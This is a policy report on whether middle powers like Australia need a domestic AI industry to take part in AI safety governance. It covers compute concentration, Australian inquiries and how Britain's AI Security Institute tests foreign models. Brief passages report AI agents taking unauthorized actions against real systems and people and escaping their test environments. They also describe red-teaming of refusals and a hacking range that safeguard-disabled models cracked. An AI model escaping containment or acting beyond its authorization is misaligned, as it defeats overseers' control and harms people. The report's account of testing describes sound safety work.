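# Sovereign AI capability for middle powers: whether taking part in AI safety governance requires a national AI industry

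## Who builds advanced AI, and what sovereign capability means

Sovereign AI capability is the degree to which a country controls the AI it relies on. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the most capable AI models, and governments elsewhere have begun to ask what would happen if those companies, or the two states that regulate them, cut off access or changed the terms. Dozens of countries now have a national strategy for "sovereign AI", according to Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, and their reasons range from national security to economic competitiveness. Some also argue on safety grounds that a country such as Australia needs its own AI developers if it is to test advanced models, write rules and standards for them, and defend itself against their misuse. The strength of that argument depends largely on what counts as having AI of one's own, which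 is hard to define.

### Models, weights and compute

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, such as drafting a letter, answering a medical question or writing software, whereas older systems did one. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's generality, meaning the range of tasks it can do, from its frontier status, which depends on how it compares with its contemporaries. A model can therefore stop being a frontier model when more capable ones appear, even if its own performance hasn't declined.

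Developers make a model by training it. They start with a very large set of numbers, use them in a calculation on large amounts of text and other data, and repeatedly adjust them slightly to bring the output closer to what it should have been. The final numbers are the model's weights, which determine how it behaves. Running the finished model is called inference. Someone sends the model a question, and a computer uses the weights to work out an answer. In *AI control, not AI creation*, an opinion piece for the Australian economic think tank CEDA, the Fujitsu executive Mahesh Krishnan puts the cost of training an advanced model at up to hundreds of millions of dollars, which the developer pays up front. Inference takes fewer resources, but it takes them every time someone uses the model. A country can therefore run models that it lacks the resources to train.

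A model's weights are stored as a set of files. Whoever has the files can run the model on their own machines, retrain it for a new purpose and study its internal workings. Many leading developers keep the weights private and sell access through an API, which lets customers send requests to the developer's servers and receive answers. Others publish the weights. Anyone can download these open-weight models, though the licence may forbid commercial use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, covers 95 "notable" models from 2025. Developers offered 45 of them through an API and withheld the training code for 80, so even someone who has the weights usually cannot see how the developer made the model or reproduce it.

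Training and inference consist of arithmetic performed on specialised chips in data centres. "Compute" usually means both this equipment and the amount of calculation it performs. Regulators like to use it as a measure because outsiders can estimate the compute behind a model even when the developer publishes nothing. EU law presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets its threshold for a frontier model at 10^26. An Nvidia H100, the field's standard unit, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take one chip some 3,000 years, or 100,000 chips about twelve days. In practice they would take longer, since chips never run at full efficiency. Compute is still only a rough measure of capability. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an openly published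 American model, achieves results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights.

### How concentrated development is

*Capability club*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), gives two figures that recur in the policy debate. The United States and China host around 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity, and in 2024 they released 73 cutting-edge AI models, while all other countries released 13. The first figure matches an estimate for May 2025 by the research group Epoch AI, which put about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in the United States and 15 per cent in China. Newer figures from Stanford HAI and from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* show much the same pattern.

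| Measure | United States | China | Elsewhere | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | 9 | Stanford HAI |
| All documented models, cumulative to 2025 | 1,618 | 849 | 1,218 | Stanford HAI |
| AI compute acquired since 2022, as of October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% | Epoch AI |

Of the nine notable models from elsewhere, five came from South Korea and one each from Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. The true total may be a little higher, because Stanford HAI charts only selected places. The change from 73 models to 80 is not reliable evidence of a trend, because Stanford HAI found that releases fell in every major region in 2025, and Epoch AI, whose database supplies the counts, keeps adding older models. Nor is the drop from 90 per cent of compute to 82, because the earlier estimate covers known clusters and the later one tracks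 chips through customs records.

In the first two rows, countries other than the United States and China account for about a third of all the models Epoch AI has documented, but only about a tenth of the notable ones in 2025. Britain has produced 229 models, France 141 and Canada 125. Many countries therefore build AI models, but very few build ones that matter at the frontier. The United States and China account for almost all of the training compute, according to a breakdown by Dror Poleg, a commentator who charts Epoch AI's data.

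Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Other countries largely rent it. The World Bank estimates that the United States accounts for 87 per cent of global cloud computing exports. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports on researchers who counted 225 cloud regions (clusters of large linked data centres) and found AI chips in 132 of them, across 33 countries. Only 24 of those countries had the equipment to train models.

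Even the country that leads in AI depends on TSMC, a Taiwanese company that fabricates almost every leading AI chip, though TSMC began operating an expansion in the United States in 2025. Chatham House concludes from such dependencies that full self-sufficiency in AI is impossible even for the two superpowers. If that is right, and the chip figures make it hard to dispute, sovereignty in AI can only be a matter of degree.

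### Middle powers

International-relations scholars have never agreed on what a middle power is, and writers on AI use the term in different ways. Chatham House applies it to countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence how the technology develops. ECFR just gives examples: the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Schwab and colleagues define a middle power more precisely, as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but carries weight through its market, its influence on neighbours or its part in international negotiations. Wealth is not a criterion, so their sample of twenty jurisdictions includes Kenya and Nigeria as well as Germany and Japan. Each of the twenty has to govern models that come from companies "it cannot license or tax".

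Schwab and colleagues use California's threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. They exclude a country from the middle powers if, according to published outside estimates, a developer headquartered there had trained a general-purpose model with at least 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026. France and Canada are awkward cases because both clearly have a domestic AI industry. Mistral AI, in France, and Cohere, in Canada, train and release general-purpose models. But both companies' estimated compute is below the threshold, so both countries stay in the sample.

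That classification relies on estimated compute, which does not measure what Mistral's models can do. A firm with a more compute-efficient training method could in principle match the leaders without reaching 10^26. The classification still reflects a real limit, since neither France nor Canada can currently regulate the development of the most capable models. It also makes the two countries useful comparisons for Australia, because they already have the kind of industry that the safety argument recommends, at a scale below the frontier.

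### What AI safety governance consists of

AI safety governance means finding out what advanced models can do and controlling their dangerous capabilities. It starts with testing, in which evaluators probe a model for hazardous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, and for signs that it will evade human control. Testing is most useful before release, when it is called pre-deployment testing. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that does this work, disclosed nineteen events across ten test runs in which AI agents took unauthorized action against real systems and people.

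Governments also make domestic rules on who must assess a model's risks, which uses are forbidden, who monitors compliance, and who must report serious incidents to whom. They negotiate common standards and agreements with other states, for instance through the G7's Hiroshima Process or the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, where the testing bodies of several countries meet. Finally, they defend against misuse by protecting hospitals, banks and power grids from attackers who use AI. ECFR cites protection from cyberattacks as one reason middle powers need guaranteed access to frontier models, arguing that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'.

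Each part of AI safety governance requires some mix of expertise, access and leverage. Expertise means knowing how models work, access means being able to examine them, and leverage means being able to make a developer or its government respond to the findings. A tester with access but no leverage can write an accurate report that nobody has to act on. A legislature that has leverage may still demand the wrong thing if it lacks expertise.

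### The layers of sovereign capability

Because no country controls everything, analysts break sovereignty into parts. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) adopts an existing set of four pillars (data, compute, models and norms) and treats each as a range from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers. Stanford HAI uses five: infrastructure, data, models, applications and talent. Krishnan lists chip supply separately. Leaving out applications, which concern how AI is used, these lists combine into six layers: chips, data centres, models, data, people and legal authority.

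In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) propose measuring sovereignty with two scores between 0 and 1. The first divides the compute a nation controls by all the compute it can draw on. The second does the same for frontier models in each generation. This usefully quantifies sovereignty but conceals where a country is vulnerable. A country could score well on compute even if all its machines contained one foreign supplier's chips, and Clancy and Naugle themselves observe that an air force flying foreign jets always relies on the partner who builds them.

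A country that controls chip design and manufacture can expand its compute without anyone's permission, but almost no country has that control. A country that only owns imported chips can keep using them, though a foreign government may decide whether it gets the next shipment. Taiwan, a middle power in Schwab and colleagues' sample, is an exception. It hosts no frontier developer but dominates the manufacture of the chips they all depend on, which shows that a country can have leverage over AI without building models.

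Domestic data centres give a country physical possession of the hardware and some assurance of service if foreign suppliers fail. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which consists of jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, which is the ability to see what a system is doing, direct it, and keep it running across computing, networks and energy. Political debate tends to miss this distinction. A ministry may legally own a data centre but be unable to keep it running without a foreign contractor.

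Whoever controls a model's weights decides when to change or retire it, and can study it for as long as they like. But controlling one model's weights does not provide a successor or a way to inspect anyone else's systems.

Data has the longest history as a sovereignty issue. By 2024, governments in East Asia and the Pacific had adopted 77 measures that require data to stay in the country or restrict its export, according to Stanford HAI. Domestic control of data protects citizens' records and helps developers train models on local languages and conditions. It does very little about a foreign model's dangerous abilities, which do not depend on where a country such as Australia stores its citizens' records.

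People are probably the most versatile layer for safety purposes, because testing, rule-making, negotiation and defence all need them. Unlike the other layers, they can resign and emigrate. A country can have many AI specialists without a frontier company. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per head in the world, according to Stanford HAI, and neither hosts a frontier developer. But these figures don't show whether those people have the right knowledge of frontier models.

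Legal authority is the one layer of sovereign capability that every state already has. It allows a government to compel companies, but it weakens quickly when a company has few staff, assets or sales in the country. The government also needs to know what to require of companies, and legal authority does not provide that knowledge.

### Four hard cases

If an American cloud company builds a data centre outside Sydney, the land and the building come under Australian law, and Australia can claim jurisdiction over what happens inside. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centre projects outside the United States, cautions that such a claim does not amount to control. A government's ability to access the data or restrict the use of the machines depends on its powers of enforcement, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. The company is also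 subject to American law. As the analyst firm theCUBE Research points out, the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement compel American companies to produce data they store anywhere in the world.

American companies operate 48 per cent of the projects in the review, weighted by investment value. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* suggests that the US government could use these companies to regulate chips already installed abroad, as a complement to export controls. Krishnan argues that hosting AI inside Australia ensures that critical data does not leave the country. That is fair for ordinary commercial transfers, but not if an American operator receives an American legal order. Australia gets the partial gain that Chatham House attributes to local infrastructure even when foreign firms build it, but it does not get security of supply in a dispute with the United States.

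If a government downloads a Chinese open-weight model, such as one of DeepSeek's, and runs it on its own isolated machines, nobody in China can switch the model off, read the queries or alter the weights. Customers of a hosted service lacked this protection in June 2026, when two Anthropic models became unavailable worldwide after a US export-control order. Chatham House considers foreign open models "significantly better" than foreign proprietary ones for countries that want AI in the public interest, but still counts them as a dependence. The developer keeps most of the training code and data, so the government cannot reproduce the model and will struggle to rule out unwanted behaviour left by training. The developer alone also decides whether the next version will be open.

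Safety evaluators can examine the Chinese model's internals for as long as they like, which is better access than they normally have to a closed American model. But they gain no leverage over the company that made it, and they can't recall copies that other people, including criminals, have downloaded.

Some states have small national models trained on imported chips, such as Singapore's SEA-LION, the United Arab Emirates' Falcon series and Chile's Latam-GPT, though Stanford HAI describes the overall footprint of these regional efforts as limited. Such a state can choose the training data and languages, keep the weights and direct the developer, but it depends on foreign suppliers for chips. *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), an index maintained by the Washington think tank CNAS, finds that Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the sovereign AI infrastructure projects it tracks, and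 that American firms appear in most projects at nearly every layer. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent after April 2026, although some of these may have undisclosed partners. If chip imports stopped, the state could keep running its existing model but might be unable to train a successor.

A middle power that trains a model posing little danger has complete authority over that model, but it has no authority over the models that pose great danger. The benefit for safety is that the country gains people who have worked on a training run and know what goes wrong in one.

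Google DeepMind is the hardest case to classify. It began as a British company, drew on British research, and still has its headquarters in London, but Google bought it in 2014 for around $500 million. Britain can tax and regulate it as a local employer, and British ministers and universities have easy access to its engineers, but Google has the weights, the chips and the final say over what to release. Statistics mostly classify DeepMind by its owner. Stanford HAI's count by organisation lists its research under Google, and its count by country credits Britain with one notable model for 2025. Schwab and colleagues place Britain among the countries without a frontier developer, even though they locate developers by headquarters, which would make DeepMind British if it were treated as a separate company.

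Their classification seems right to the extent that control is what matters, but it makes Britain look more like Australia than it is. Unlike most middle powers, Britain has one of the world's leading AI laboratories a short train ride from its testing institute. Chatham House writes that just one UK-founded frontier lab could make all the difference to Britain's prospects of sovereign AI. Such a lab was founded there, but it was later sold. The sale suggests that a country can supply the talent and early research and still lose control, unless someone with an interest in keeping the company at home has some control over its ownership.

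### A domestic industry and a capable state

DeepMind also shows why it helps to separate two meanings of "national AI capability". A domestic AI industry consists of companies that train general-purpose models and are both based in the country and controlled from it. Firms that only host or adapt other people's models do not count. State technical capacity is the government's own staff, tools and compute for understanding and testing AI. The skills overlap and people move between the two, but the employers and purposes differ. Mistral's engineers, for example, work for Mistral, and their knowledge is the company's until the French government hires them, consults them or passes laws that bind them.

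State capacity can exist without a frontier industry. Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined have created an AI safety institute or an equivalent evaluation body, and by their definition none of the eleven hosts a frontier developer. In Britain, Japan and Canada, the state carries out evaluations itself, and developers take part by agreement. Of the eleven bodies, only the European AI Office has powers to act on evaluation findings. Legislatures chose to give the others limited authority from the start, and a national AI company would not by itself change that.

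The tally is less informative about quality. Schwab and colleagues recorded which bodies exist and what their mandates are, but left staffing, budgets and technical skill to later research. An institute with a handful of employees therefore counts the same as Britain's.

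## The argument that safety governance needs a domestic AI industry

An AI safety institute can exist in a country that has no AI companies. Whether it can do its job there is harder to settle. The argument that it can't goes like this:

1. To take a meaningful part in AI safety governance, a country needs expertise, access and leverage.
2. Expertise, access and leverage come from having AI developers at home.
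3. So a country without developers of its own can only accept rules and assurances made elsewhere.

Australians rarely state the argument in this form, but its parts are familiar there. In its response to a Senate report on the local technology sector, the Australian Government (2026) called sovereign AI capability essential if Australia is to shape the technology in line with its interests and values. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, a Sydney foreign-policy think tank, warned that the country risks becoming a "policy-taker" and complained that the industry minister, Tim Ayres, had said nothing about dependence on foreign compute, models or safety standards.

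The argument depends heavily on what counts as taking a "meaningful" part in governance. A workable standard is that a government can check a developer's safety claims for itself and can sometimes get the developer to change something as a result. By this standard the first premise is hard to dispute, since checking takes expertise and access, and getting changes made takes leverage. Attending a summit would be too weak a standard, because any invited country would meet it, and dictating terms to the whole industry would be too strict, because perhaps only the United States and China could ever do so.

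The second premise is more doubtful. A domestic developer would help. Engineers who have trained large models know how training goes wrong, and some later join or advise the government. Officials can visit a company in their own capital, question its staff, fine it, license it or withdraw its subsidies. But the conclusion follows only if a country can't get these things in any other way. If Australia can hire experts from abroad, obtain access by contract or law, and bargain with its market or minerals, it isn't helpless without developers of its own. Taiwan already has leverage over frontier developers because it makes their chips.

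A domestic developer also doesn't give a government access to other companies' models, and it provides leverage over those companies only if the government can trade inspection of its own company's models for inspection of foreign ones. Expertise gained from a domestic developer is easier to apply to foreign models. The safety case for having a domestic developer therefore rests mainly on expertise, unless that developer itself builds the most dangerous models.

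### Four claims about what a country needs

Someone who says that Australia needs sovereign AI for the sake of safety could mean any of these:

1. It needs a frontier developer, an Australian counterpart to Anthropic or OpenAI.
2. It needs some developer of general-purpose models, even if those models are well behind the frontier, as France has Mistral.
3. It needs compute and skilled people, who might work for universities or the government.
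4. It needs only a market that developers want to sell into and a legal system that can bind them.

Claims 1 to 3 each give a necessary condition for taking part in governance, and each condition is weaker than the one before. A frontier developer is also a developer of general-purpose models, and any developer needs compute and skilled people. Evidence that a country can take part without compute and skilled people would therefore refute all three claims, while evidence that it can do so without a frontier developer would refute only claim 1. Claim 4 differs because the word "only" means that a market and a legal system are sufficient. If they are, claims 1 to 3 are all false.

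| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| A frontier developer is necessary | A country without one tests frontier models itself and gets their developers to fix what it finds |
| Some general-purpose developer is necessary | A country with no such developer does the same |
| Compute and skilled people are necessary | A country with neither does the same, for instance by relying on an ally's evaluators |
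| A market and a legal system are enough | A country with a large market and enforceable rules still can't tell whether developers are complying |

One counterexample is enough in principle to refute a claim of necessity, but people will argue over whether it was a special case. Although Britain has no frontier developer on the usual definition, Google DeepMind is based in London, so Australia would learn less from a British success than from a Japanese one.

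A domestic AI industry could also be sufficient without being necessary, so that any country with one would get the expertise, access and leverage it needs. France, which has Mistral, and Canada, which has Cohere, are good test cases. If their governments still can't examine American frontier models, an industry of that size isn't sufficient.

The most modest position is that a domestic AI industry helps but is not necessary. It might make experts easier to recruit or get a country's negotiators a better hearing, even though other countries manage without one. No single case can refute this claim. Testing it requires comparing otherwise similar countries, which is difficult because countries with AI companies also tend to be richer and have stronger universities. Even if an industry helps a little, spending the same money on a safety institute might help more.

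### Who holds what in Australia

Claim 1 has few open supporters in Australia. The AI adviser Simon Kriss comes fairly close. In *Sovereign Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 news report in The Nightly, he said that Australia risked espionage, sabotage and cyberattacks unless it built its own foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt to particular tasks). He also objected to AI that rests on an American president's values. This position is claim 2, and the reasons for it are mostly about security and culture. In the same report, Monash University professor Geoff Webb said that Australia did not need an entirely domestic platform but did need the skills and infrastructure to understand, control and adapt AI systems, which is closer to claim 3. Raff Ciccone, the Labor senator who chairs parliament's intelligence and security committee, told Capital Brief (2026) that any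 sovereign capability depends on training experts and engineers now.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the government's fullest statement on the subject in a speech, *AI in Australia's interests*, at the University of Sydney on 15 July 2026. He announced an Office of AI in his own department and a set of mandatory national standards, with legislation to follow in early 2027. He argued that a country that always depends on someone else will always be vulnerable, and that "others will write the rules" if Australia hangs back or if its states and companies each negotiate alone. He wanted "more Australian companies and global firms developing AI here", but these are two quite different things. An American company that trained a model in New South Wales might bring jobs and some influence, but Australia would not control the model.

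The speech's own evidence favours claim 4. Albanese pointed to Australia's ban on social media for children under 16, which more than 20 countries have copied or are copying. Australia has no large social media company of its own, but it had a legal system and a government willing to use it. On AI, Albanese's bargaining power came from Australia's plentiful land and energy. Developers need both, so Australia can set terms before they build, even without an Australian developer.

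The precedent is limited, however, because a government can set a minimum age without examining a platform's code, whereas a rule about dangerous capabilities has little practical effect unless someone can measure them. Whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon is a technical question, but Albanese also told the audience that the real issues with AI are economic, legal, social and moral, not technical. His view is reasonable when applied to what data centres should pay for electricity, which took up much of the speech.

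The Australian Academy of Science replied the same day in *To make AI work for Australia's interests*. The academy's president, Sam Berkovic, welcomed the new office but said that Australia had to build capability as well as coordinate policy. The academy's main evidence was the June 2026 withdrawal, in which Australian researchers and companies lost access to leading American models. Its *Submission* to a parliamentary inquiry later that year calls sovereign capability critical to Australia's ability to manage the regulation, development and adoption of AI.

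The academy uses "capability" to mean computing infrastructure, scientific knowledge, data and a skilled workforce, so its position is a version of claim 3. It asks for A$200 million a year over ten years for high-performance computing, and it wants Australia to build specialised models for fighting bushfires, improving health care and protecting the Great Barrier Reef. It doesn't explain how building a bushfire model would help a regulator judge a frontier model. Presumably, researchers who have built one kind of model can learn to examine another. But the academy's conduct suggests that Australia already has some people who can do this. According to the Australian Academy of Science's *Data centres alone won't make Australia an AI nation*, the academy's head of science policy, Hayley Teasdale, said that the controls developers should keep in place while testing a model with its safeguards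 lowered are technical questions, and offered the academy's experts to help the government answer them.

*Made in Australia*, a 2025 policy statement by the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering (ATSE), warns that Australian researchers, small companies and public bodies would face "limited influence over standards and governance" if global technology companies built and controlled all of the country's important AI facilities. It lists this risk alongside restricted access and higher costs. The warning is narrower than the claim that a country needs its own AI industry to take part in safety governance. ATSE gives no example of a country that lost influence in this way, and doesn't explain how owning a data centre would give anyone a say over safety standards.

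ATSE's proposed remedy is five to seven government-owned "AI factories", computing centres attached to research institutions, which would cost A$4.5 billion to A$5 billion over five years. The plan includes the capacity to train a foundation model, so it also falls partly under claim 2. It lists an AI safety institute separately, which suggests that even ATSE does not expect the computing centres to produce testing skill as a by-product.

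Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford known for his book on existential risk, shares the fear but argues for a safety institute. In The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025), he says that Australia risks having "little say" over AI systems that will increasingly affect its future, and that an institute would let it help guide the technology internationally. The article adds that an institute would reduce Australia's dependence on others for technical safety work without the political risk of a new AI law that American technology companies were already lobbying against. Neither Ord nor the article calls for an Australian AI developer. Statements like Ord's support building technical capacity in government, though people sometimes cite them in support of sovereign AI.

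Australia has since set up its institute, and officials have described what the government still lacks. Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate, the national electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, told a parliamentary inquiry in October 2026 that the agency already had access to the most advanced frontier models. Yet it was learning about AI agents that escaped their test environments "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations", according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'*. This strongly supports the first premise, because the agency had experts and access to finished models but could not make companies report what had gone wrong. Bradshaw suggested that Australia could compel companies to provide early access for testing, and several departments wanted American companies to train models on Australian soil to gain "access and influence".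 These legal and commercial remedies would work through foreign developers.

### The parliamentary inquiries

Australian parliamentary committees have repeatedly considered sovereign capability since 2024, usually as one item among many. In June 2024, a Senate committee examining government technology purchasing reported that officials and suppliers used "sovereignty" and "sovereign capability" as buzzwords, without understanding them well or applying them consistently. A company could count as Australian if it had an Australian business number, even if foreigners owned it, according to The Canberra Times' *Canberra firms lose govt tech contracts as APS expertise questioned*. Later that year, a joint committee on the public sector's use of AI asked, in the Parliament of Australia's *Terms of Reference* (2024), whether the overseas origin of most AI tools in use raised sovereign capability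 issues. The Parliament of Australia's *Final report* from another Senate inquiry recommended more government support for sovereign AI capability in areas where Australia already has an advantage. None of these committees focused mainly on the safety of frontier models.

Two inquiries in 2026 came closer. On 13 May the Senate referred AI and data centres to its environment and communications committee. The terms of reference (Parliament of Australia, *Artificial intelligence and data centres*, 2026) cover data centre regulation, the government's deals with global AI companies, and the effects on communities, industries, water and energy. They don't include sovereign capability, but submitters raised it. ATSE (2026) urged the government to make it a national priority so that Australia could make the most of the economic opportunity. *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*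 (Hendry, 2026) reports that local companies and AI experts told a Senate committee in October that Australia should build domestic capability from the ground up and not rely solely on American companies training models there. They wanted the government to buy from local suppliers even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements.

On 20 August both houses set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which the opposition had proposed and the government supported. The lawyers Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) count 13 areas of focus in *From patchwork to playbook*, including national security, the adequacy of existing laws and data sovereignty. According to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*, the committee's final report, published in November with 46 recommendations, supports training frontier models in Australia and reserving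 some computing capacity for domestic use.

The committee's safety proposals don't depend on an Australian developer. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the committee wants more money for the Australian AI Safety Institute, deadlines for reporting incidents, and evaluators inside the laboratories with "employee-like access". Laboratories that train models overseas could meet the same requirements through the international network of safety institutes. The government had already announced that it would make such evaluation mandatory and create a regulator to enforce it. Both the committee and the government are therefore relying on law, a testing institute and cooperative allies, a mixture of claims 3 and 4. Neither has yet shown that this approach will work, since the rules aren't in force.

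The Australian Academy of Science was disappointed that the committee had not costed or funded public computing infrastructure. In the academy's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom*, its secretary for policy, Margaret Sheil, argued that research capability would make the country "a stronger partner" in negotiations for access to the most advanced models. Her claim is easier to defend than the academy's earlier statement that capability is critical to regulation, because she argued only that capability helps.

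### Aaronson's case against building

Susan Aaronson, an American scholar of trade and technology policy, made the most developed case against an Australian foundation model in a 2024 article for the United States Studies Centre at the University of Sydney. Aaronson was responding to people such as Elanor Huntington of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, who had argued that foreign models pose security and reliability risks and might not suit Australian conditions. Aaronson found these concerns understandable but argued that building an Australian model would be expensive, difficult and risky.

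According to the article, a successful developer needs data, large sums of capital, expertise and fast computing infrastructure. Australia has expertise in fields such as computer vision and robotics, but it doesn't have data on the scale of larger countries, and Aaronson doubted that taxpayers would pay for the rest. The US government's spending on AI research grew by nearly 30 per cent in three years, to about US$3.1 billion in 2024, and Saudi Arabia announced a plan to invest about US$40 billion. Germany, a much larger economy than Australia, was nearly doubling its funding to almost €1 billion over two years and still could not keep up.

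These figures cover public money, and private spending widens the gap. According to ATSE, Amazon alone planned to spend A$20 billion expanding its data centres in Sydney and Melbourne, at least four times the cost of ATSE's five-year programme.

The spending would also continue after a model was built. Developers earn money from advertising or subscriptions, and Aaronson thought it unclear whether either could sustain them. If not, governments might end up supporting AI companies for years, as they do steelmakers. Other techniques could replace foundation models, leaving Australia with an expensive investment in the wrong technology. That hasn't happened so far, but newer models soon overtake even the best ones, so a country can waste its money even if it backs the right technology. For safety, the more important cost may be that money spent on training a model can't be used to pay evaluators.

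Aaronson's last objection is that if many countries reason as Australia might, together they could produce more AI than the market can absorb. France, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had each decided that they needed sovereign AI, and each decision may make sense alone. But with a surplus, models would become a commodity, and governments trying to keep their national companies alive might "dump" the excess abroad at low prices. Criminals and rogue agents would then get AI more easily. If this is right, policies that countries adopt for their own safety would make all of them less safe.

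The steel comparison is weaker here. Steelmakers dump steel because they have produced too much of it, but anyone can copy a model's files for almost nothing, so a single open release spreads a capability as widely as a glut would. Middle powers also show little sign of producing a glut, since so few notable models come from outside the United States and China. The risk seems to depend on how capable a model is and whether its developer publishes the weights. A subsidised developer would have a reason to publish them, though, because giving a model away is one of the few ways a latecomer can win users.

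Aaronson argues that Australia should instead develop a strategy for sharing data across sectors and strengthen incentives for skilled people to live, work and study there.

### How the advocates reply

The advocates' proposals address most of Aaronson's objections, though they do not answer them point by point. To raise capital, the Academy of Science proposes charging AI providers, large cloud companies and data centre operators a levy of 2.5 per cent of revenue, modelled on the levies that fund Australian agricultural research. Taxpayers would not pay the levy directly, though companies might pass the cost on to their customers. Teasdale also argues that waiting would cost more, because the government will pay significantly more for access to computing infrastructure over the coming decades. Teasdale may be right, but the academy has not estimated the extra cost.

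ATSE wants Australia to compete in areas where foreign companies have less to offer, by building smaller models with the high-quality public datasets it has spent decades developing on health, the environment, minerals and agriculture. This is close to Aaronson's own advice about sharing data. The two disagree mainly about whether the state should also own the computing hardware and train the models. ATSE's emphasis on shared facilities also reduces the opportunity cost, since universities and start-ups could use them for other work if interest in foundation models declined.

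The advocates' case has grown stronger since Aaronson wrote in 2024. The danger of relying on foreign models was hypothetical then, but the June 2026 withdrawal made it real. Cori Stewart, who runs the robotics and AI centre ARM Hub, told Information Age a month later that everything could go "at the flick of a switch" unless Australia created its own sovereign AI. But the specialised models that the academies propose would not have replaced what Australians lost that month. The Academy of Science seems to accept this, since its submission also recommends partnerships with other countries to secure access to frontier models.

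Neither academy addresses the fear that state-backed models will spread dangerous capabilities. That fear mostly does not apply to their specialised models, since a system that predicts bushfires is of little use to a criminal. For the same reason, its builders would learn little about the models that worry safety evaluators, and Australia would gain no influence over the companies that make those models. Builders would learn more from a model closer to the frontier, but Aaronson's objections about cost and proliferation would apply to it much more strongly.

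## Testing models that another country built

A government can learn what AI models do by testing them, even if it trains none itself. Britain is the best example of how far this can go. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), set up by the government in 2023, examines American companies' models, often before their release, and publishes many of the results. Bloomberg describes it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Britain has no independent frontier developer, so if safety governance requires a domestic one, AISI should struggle.

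### What a government tester does

Testers start with a harm that worries the government, such as a criminal using AI to break into a company, and turn it into a task with a result they can check. In AISI's hardest hacking test, called Zero Energy, the model has to take control of a fictional company's research computers. It succeeds if it obtains a scrambled form of the administrator's password.

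Next they build a place for the model to work. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a "cyber range" or simulated company network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). In earlier ranges, the testers had planted a weakness for the model to find, but they planted none in Zero Energy, so a model had to discover a way in that they didn't know about.

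The testers then turn the model into an agent by connecting it to software that lets it type commands, read the results and carry on for hours without human help. They run it many times, because the same model can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, and they give older models the same task for comparison. Afterwards they study how the model got its result. They could not learn from a success rate alone, for instance, that an error in Zero Energy's router had given the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended.

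Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and a separate kind of test measures how hard it is to get round those refusals. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a republished New York Times report, describes four AISI experts asking a chatbot in various ways for help with making anthrax. When it refused, they attacked it with their own algorithm. Zero Energy, by contrast, measures what a model could do if it never refused. Testers also look for harmful behaviour that nobody requested, which is harder to provoke on purpose.

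### What each level of access allows

How much testers can learn depends on what the developer gives them.

Testers with an ordinary account on the public service can measure what any customer, including a criminal, could get out of the model. This access suits tests of safeguards, which have to be switched on for the test to mean anything, but it is poor for measuring ability. If the model fails at a hacking task, the testers can't always tell whether it lacks the skill or isn't using it, and someone may later find a way round refusals that work today. Testers also can't start until the model is released to the public.

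To measure a model's ability, testers need a version with the safeguards removed. OpenAI's models had their cyber safeguards disabled for Zero Energy, and *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results therefore don't show how the models perform with safeguards on. Even if a model fails without safeguards, that doesn't prove it is harmless, because it might have succeeded with better tools or a bigger budget. A success doesn't prove that real attackers would get through either. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff watching the network, and AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login details because it didn't work well in the simulation. Testers also can't learn from a finished model how the company made it or what more advanced models the company is developing.

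Outside evaluators need a developer's internal records to assess how far AI is speeding up its research, because they can't work this out by questioning a finished model. Anthropic gave METR, an American non-profit evaluator, access to such records for this purpose. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research and development.

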